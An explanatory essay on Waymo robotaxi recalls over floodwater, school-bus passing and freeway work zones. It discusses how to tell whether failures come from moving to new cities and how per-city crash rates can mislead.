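Suppose a situation s, such as a flooded road, comes up eₛ times per mile in a city, and the car fails in a fraction fₛ of those encounters. Then

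failures per mile = Σₛ eₛ fₛ

A move can raise how often cars meet a hazard or how often they fail when they meet it. For example, cars might meet deep water on a fast road once in 10 million miles in a dry city and once in 500,000 miles in a flood-prone one, and drive into it half the time in both. Moving from the dry city to the flood-prone one would then raise failures from one in 20 million miles to one in a million. The cars would be no worse at handling floods, but the new city would have exposed a general fault. If the cars instead fail in a larger share of encounters after a move, perhaps because local rules differ, the new city has helped cause the failures.

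A general fault can recur anywhere and needs a change to the shared software, while a local fault may need only a corrected map, a local rule or some local training data.

The size of a recall is poor evidence of whether a fault is specific to one city. Waymo's cars share their software, so the company might recall the whole fleet for a fault that only one city's streets could trigger. How the software failed and whether the same thing happened elsewhere are more useful evidence.

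### Floodwater in San Antonio

Waymo began operating in 60 square miles of San Antonio in February 2026. *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (Navarro and Clayton, 2026) reports that floodwater stranded one Waymo car there in April, and that a flood swept another into Salado Creek on April 20. Both cars were empty, and nobody was hurt.

According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the second car was on a road with a 40 mph limit when it detected floodwater that might be impassable and continued at reduced speed. Waymo describes the general defect as a risk that its cars may slow for a flooded lane on faster roads without stopping. The car had recognized the flood, at least roughly, but its decision to continue was wrong. Slowing down is sensible for a puddle, but the surface of the water doesn't show how deep it is. More pictures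 of floods in Texas wouldn't have helped much if the planner still responded to a possible flood by slowing down.

The recall covers software going back to March 2022, almost four years before the San Antonio launch. That doesn't prove the 2022 version would have driven into the creek, but it is consistent with San Antonio's weather exposing an existing fault. Flooding problems in other cities are stronger evidence of this. In May, a downpour stranded a Waymo car in Atlanta (CultureMap San Antonio, *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident*, 2026). On November 18, several Waymo cars got stuck on flooded streets in San Francisco (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026).

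On the day of the accident, Waymo narrowed the cars' operating limits as a first remedy, using weather controls and map changes to exclude times and places with a high risk of flooding on faster roads. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), the letter acknowledging the recall, confirms that all 3,791 affected vehicles had received this interim update. NHTSA also required Waymo to file an amended report describing the final remedy, which was still in development.

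Public rides in San Antonio resumed in September, five months after the accident. By then, Waymo had updated its software to better detect floodwater and change route, and had adjusted its alerts to react quickly to heavy rain. These changes seem to be at least part of the final remedy, but CultureMap San Antonio doesn't connect them with the amended report, so it is unclear whether Waymo has formally completed the recall.

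A car can also be too cautious about water. Traffic Technology Today describes a Waymo that stalled on a wet road in Austin in early May while human drivers in the next lane got through without difficulty. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) reports that a Waymo stopped in front of water spouting from manhole covers during the November storm in San Francisco, blocking one of the only passable lanes. Stopping is better than driving into the water, but a blocked lane can hold up an ambulance.

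Wet weather makes such needless stops more common even if the software judges each puddle just as well. Suppose cars wrongly stop at one harmless puddle in a thousand. A fleet that passes 500 puddles on an ordinary day would block a lane every other day on average, but if it passed 50,000 in a storm, it would block a lane about 50 times a day. It may then be best to keep the cars off the road. On November 23, Waymo paused rides in the Bay Area ahead of forecast storms, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026).

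### School buses in Austin and Atlanta

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm. In September 2025, an Atlanta television station broadcast a video of a Waymo driving around one, according to WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*. When NHTSA opened an investigation that October, it said the car had first stopped, then crossed in front of the bus, close to students who were getting off, and driven down the other side past the extended stop arm.

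Austin's school district knew of 20 illegal passes in the school year by early January, according to Campus Safety Magazine's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026). In one, the car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The same article reports that Atlanta's public schools recorded six illegal passes.

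A difference in local law was a plausible cause. In California, where Waymo did much of its early driving, oncoming drivers don't have to stop for a school bus if the road has at least two lanes in each direction. In Texas they do, unless something physically divides the road. Software that applied California's rule in Austin would pass buses illegally, which would be a case of concept shift.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives a different explanation. The cars have a feature that keeps them from obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. On August 20, 2025, Waymo released software with a new method of predicting what other road users intend to do. After that, the software sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the path.

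The feature was older and hadn't caused this behaviour before. Waymo deployed the new release widely in mid-September, and the first failure it attributes to the fault occurred on September 22. On this account, the failures began when an update to shared software, rather than a move, broke something the cars could already do. The same update could have caused them in any city with school buses.

Waymo sent a software fix to all 3,067 affected vehicles between November 5 and 17. The new software no longer prioritizes clearing the way over staying stopped for a school bus. When it filed the recall on December 10, Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions. The company considered the fix sufficient and refused a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*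 (2025).

More violations followed, including one described in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator. On the morning of January 12, an empty Waymo met an oncoming school bus on an undivided Austin street with two through lanes in each direction. The car stopped and asked a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered no, and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. The district reported another case two days later.

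Californian and Texan law differ on this kind of street, yet the car stopped and sent the right question to a remote assistant. The software evidently handled the local rule well enough, but the assistant's wrong answer overrode it. The NTSB hasn't yet determined why the assistant got it wrong. A company that relies on remote help in a new city therefore has to check the accuracy of its assistants' answers as well as its software. It could test the assistants on recorded scenes with known answers.

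Waymo has defended its record by saying that its rate of injury crashes involving pedestrians is one-twelfth that of human drivers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025). This is good evidence about the overall danger to pedestrians, but a car could hit very few people and still pass more school buses than human drivers do.

A fair comparison would count illegal passes per encounter with a stopped bus, for both Waymo's cars and human drivers on the same streets. On January 12, four human drivers illegally passed the bus before the Waymo did, and a fifth did so afterward. But investigators looked at that stop because a Waymo had failed there, so it can't show how often human drivers typically do this.

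In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the violations it had identified came after Waymo completed the update, so the fix didn't eliminate the problem. The violation rate may still have fallen, because the period after the fix was much longer than the period before it. If NHTSA counted up to November 2026, there were roughly four times as many school days after the fix as between the first known failure and the fix. At a constant rate, about four-fifths of the violations would have come after the fix, even with no growth in the fleet.

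Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that the regulator keeps its total count confidential, which rules out a better calculation. The blog also quotes Waymo's reply that the company has made significant improvements and received no citations since March. Part of that period fell in the summer holidays, and a car can break the law without getting a ticket.

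Waymo's explanation covers the failures before the November 2025 update. A remote assistant's mistake was one cause of the later failures, and there may be others. Local conditions, such as where bus stops are placed on wide streets, could have contributed to other failures, but the published accounts don't identify any such cause.

### Freeway work zones in Phoenix and San Francisco

Serious failures also occurred in cities that Waymo had served for years, which suggests that unfamiliar places were not the main source of them. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 cases in which its cars drove into freeway construction zones that spring. In six cases in Phoenix, the cars drove past ramp closure signs, and in seven in the San Francisco Bay Area, they drove between the cones that marked a closed lane.

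Waymo says the failures happened because the software either didn't recognize the construction zone or gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. The second cause resembles the school-bus fault, in which a car broke one rule because it gave another too much priority. Neither cause is obviously connected to a particular city.

Roadworks can change a familiar road overnight, so a car can face a distribution shift without moving to a new place. In Ghosh and colleagues' study, the planners' trouble with roadworks was also mostly general rather than specific to particular places.

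The comparison with San Antonio and Austin is imperfect because a company can know a city's streets well and still have less experience on its freeways. But it shows that years of service in a city don't protect a fleet from this kind of failure.

Waymo suspended freeway driving, updated the software in all 3,871 affected vehicles by June 29, and added ways to identify planned closures in advance. The new software is better at recognizing construction zones, gives them more priority, and slows the car if it may be in one. According to *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026), the cars were about to return to Bay Area freeways at the end of July.

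The problem came back in the autumn, when Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes eight times between October 1 and November 6. The company updated the software on November 6 so that the cars would encounter such lanes less often, but a few days later three more drove into a coned-off construction zone, according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). The next day, a Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder to overtake police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock.

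California, where Waymo had long experience, then banned the company's driverless cars from its freeways, citing an imminent danger to public safety from cars repeatedly entering construction zones. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that Waymo soon stopped freeway trips nationwide. The company knew of no collisions or injuries in the 11 cases. The November recall covered 4,488 vehicles, and keeping them off freeways was still the only remedy at the end of the month.

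Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the other November recall was for cars that failed to stay stopped when police officers directed traffic by hand. Rivers describes the fault as affecting the whole fleet, and a car that moves off against an officer's signal to stop needs correcting everywhere, although the fault could in principle be partly local because gestures can vary from place to place.

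### Why some cities report more failures

Waymo's 19 or 20 recorded violations in Austin and six in Atlanta don't show that it drove worse in Austin. The bus in the January case carried several outside cameras, including ones that photograph vehicles passing its stop arms. If 90% of buses have such cameras in one city and 10% in another, the same driving will produce about nine times as many recorded violations in the first. A school district that examines the footage carefully will find still more.

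The number of school buses the cars encounter matters just as much. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, according to NHTSA. The 12 citations linked to the software fault came over about seven weeks, or about one per 1.2 million miles. But miles driven at midnight involve no school buses, so a city where the cars work mainly in the evening could have a low rate per mile even if they passed every stopped bus they met.

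Recorded failures also tend to cluster. The 13 construction-zone cases in the June recall occurred on only three days, because cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same site. These cases are weaker evidence about typical performance than 13 unrelated failures would be. One badly marked junction that 50 cars pass in an evening may make a city look much worse than another.

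Crash counts without mileage have the same weakness. In May 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into Avride, a robotaxi company that works with Uber, after 16 crashes in four months in Dallas, according to The Next Web's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (2026). The regulator's description of "excessive assertiveness and insufficient capability" is serious, but the count doesn't show whether Dallas was harder for Avride than another city would have been. That comparison would require the miles driven in both cities and the same definition of a crash.

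### Comparing crash rates between cities

A crash rate per mile avoids some of these problems. But Waymo's overall rate of about 0.7 injury crashes per million miles combines five cities, so it can be low even if the rate in one of them is high. The five cities do not include San Antonio.

If a new city contributed 5 million of the 270 million miles and had an injury-crash rate three times Waymo's average elsewhere, it would add about seven extra crashes. Waymo's overall advantage over human drivers would fall only from 82% to about 81%. Waymo could therefore drive much worse in a city it recently entered without much change in the overall figure.

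Separate figures for each city would help, but small crash counts would make them uncertain. If a new city had 7 injury crashes in its first 5 million miles, its rate would be 1.4 per million, twice the average. The 95% interval would run from about 0.6 to 2.9, so the true rate could be below average or about four times the average. The interval assumes that crashes happen independently, and it would be wider if they clustered.

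Waymo would need to drive roughly 13 million miles in the new city to have about an 80% chance of detecting a true doubling of the rate, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. CultureMap San Antonio reports that the local fleet has a few dozen cars. Fifty cars driving 150 miles a day each would take nearly five years to drive that far, and the company would have replaced the software many times by then.

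Crash rates can also differ between two cities because of where and when the cars drive. Suppose human drivers have 2 injury crashes per million miles on quiet roads and 6 in busy city centres, and robotaxis have a quarter as many in both settings. The table shows what happens if the fleet drives mostly on quiet roads in an old city and mostly in the busy centre of a new one.

| | Old city | New city |
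|---|---|---|
| Share of miles in the busy centre | 20% | 80% |
| Robotaxi crashes per million miles | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Human crashes per million miles, same mix of roads | 2.8 | 5.2 |
| Robotaxi rate as a share of the human rate | 25% | 25% |

The robotaxis' crash rate is nearly twice as high in the new city, although they drive equally well in both cities. To remove this effect, analysts have to weight the human crash rate by the roads the cars use. They also have to compare a service that runs all night with people who drive at night, when fatigue and alcohol cause more crashes.

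Crash records from cities where Waymo has operated longer also include crashes by software it has since replaced, while a new city's record starts with recent versions. A new city could therefore have a lower crash rate even if its streets were harder for the current software. Comparing cities over the same months, with the same software release, would avoid this problem but leave fewer miles to compare.

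The available figures therefore don't show that Waymo has more injury crashes per mile in newer cities than in older ones, but they don't rule out a substantial difference either. Only one of the events in the recalls and related investigations involved a known injury. In January 2026, a driverless car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Santa Monica is in the Los Angeles area, which Waymo had served before it entered Austin. One crash doesn't show that older cities are more dangerous, but it is another reason not to judge the new cities by their best-known failures.

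Even perfect injury statistics would miss most of the failures the recalls describe, because the flood accident, the school-bus violations covered by the December recall and the 11 closed-lane cases in autumn injured nobody. To learn whether a move makes such failures more likely, a company would have to count how often its cars encounter stopped buses, flooded roads and lane closures in each city, then publish how often they handle them correctly.
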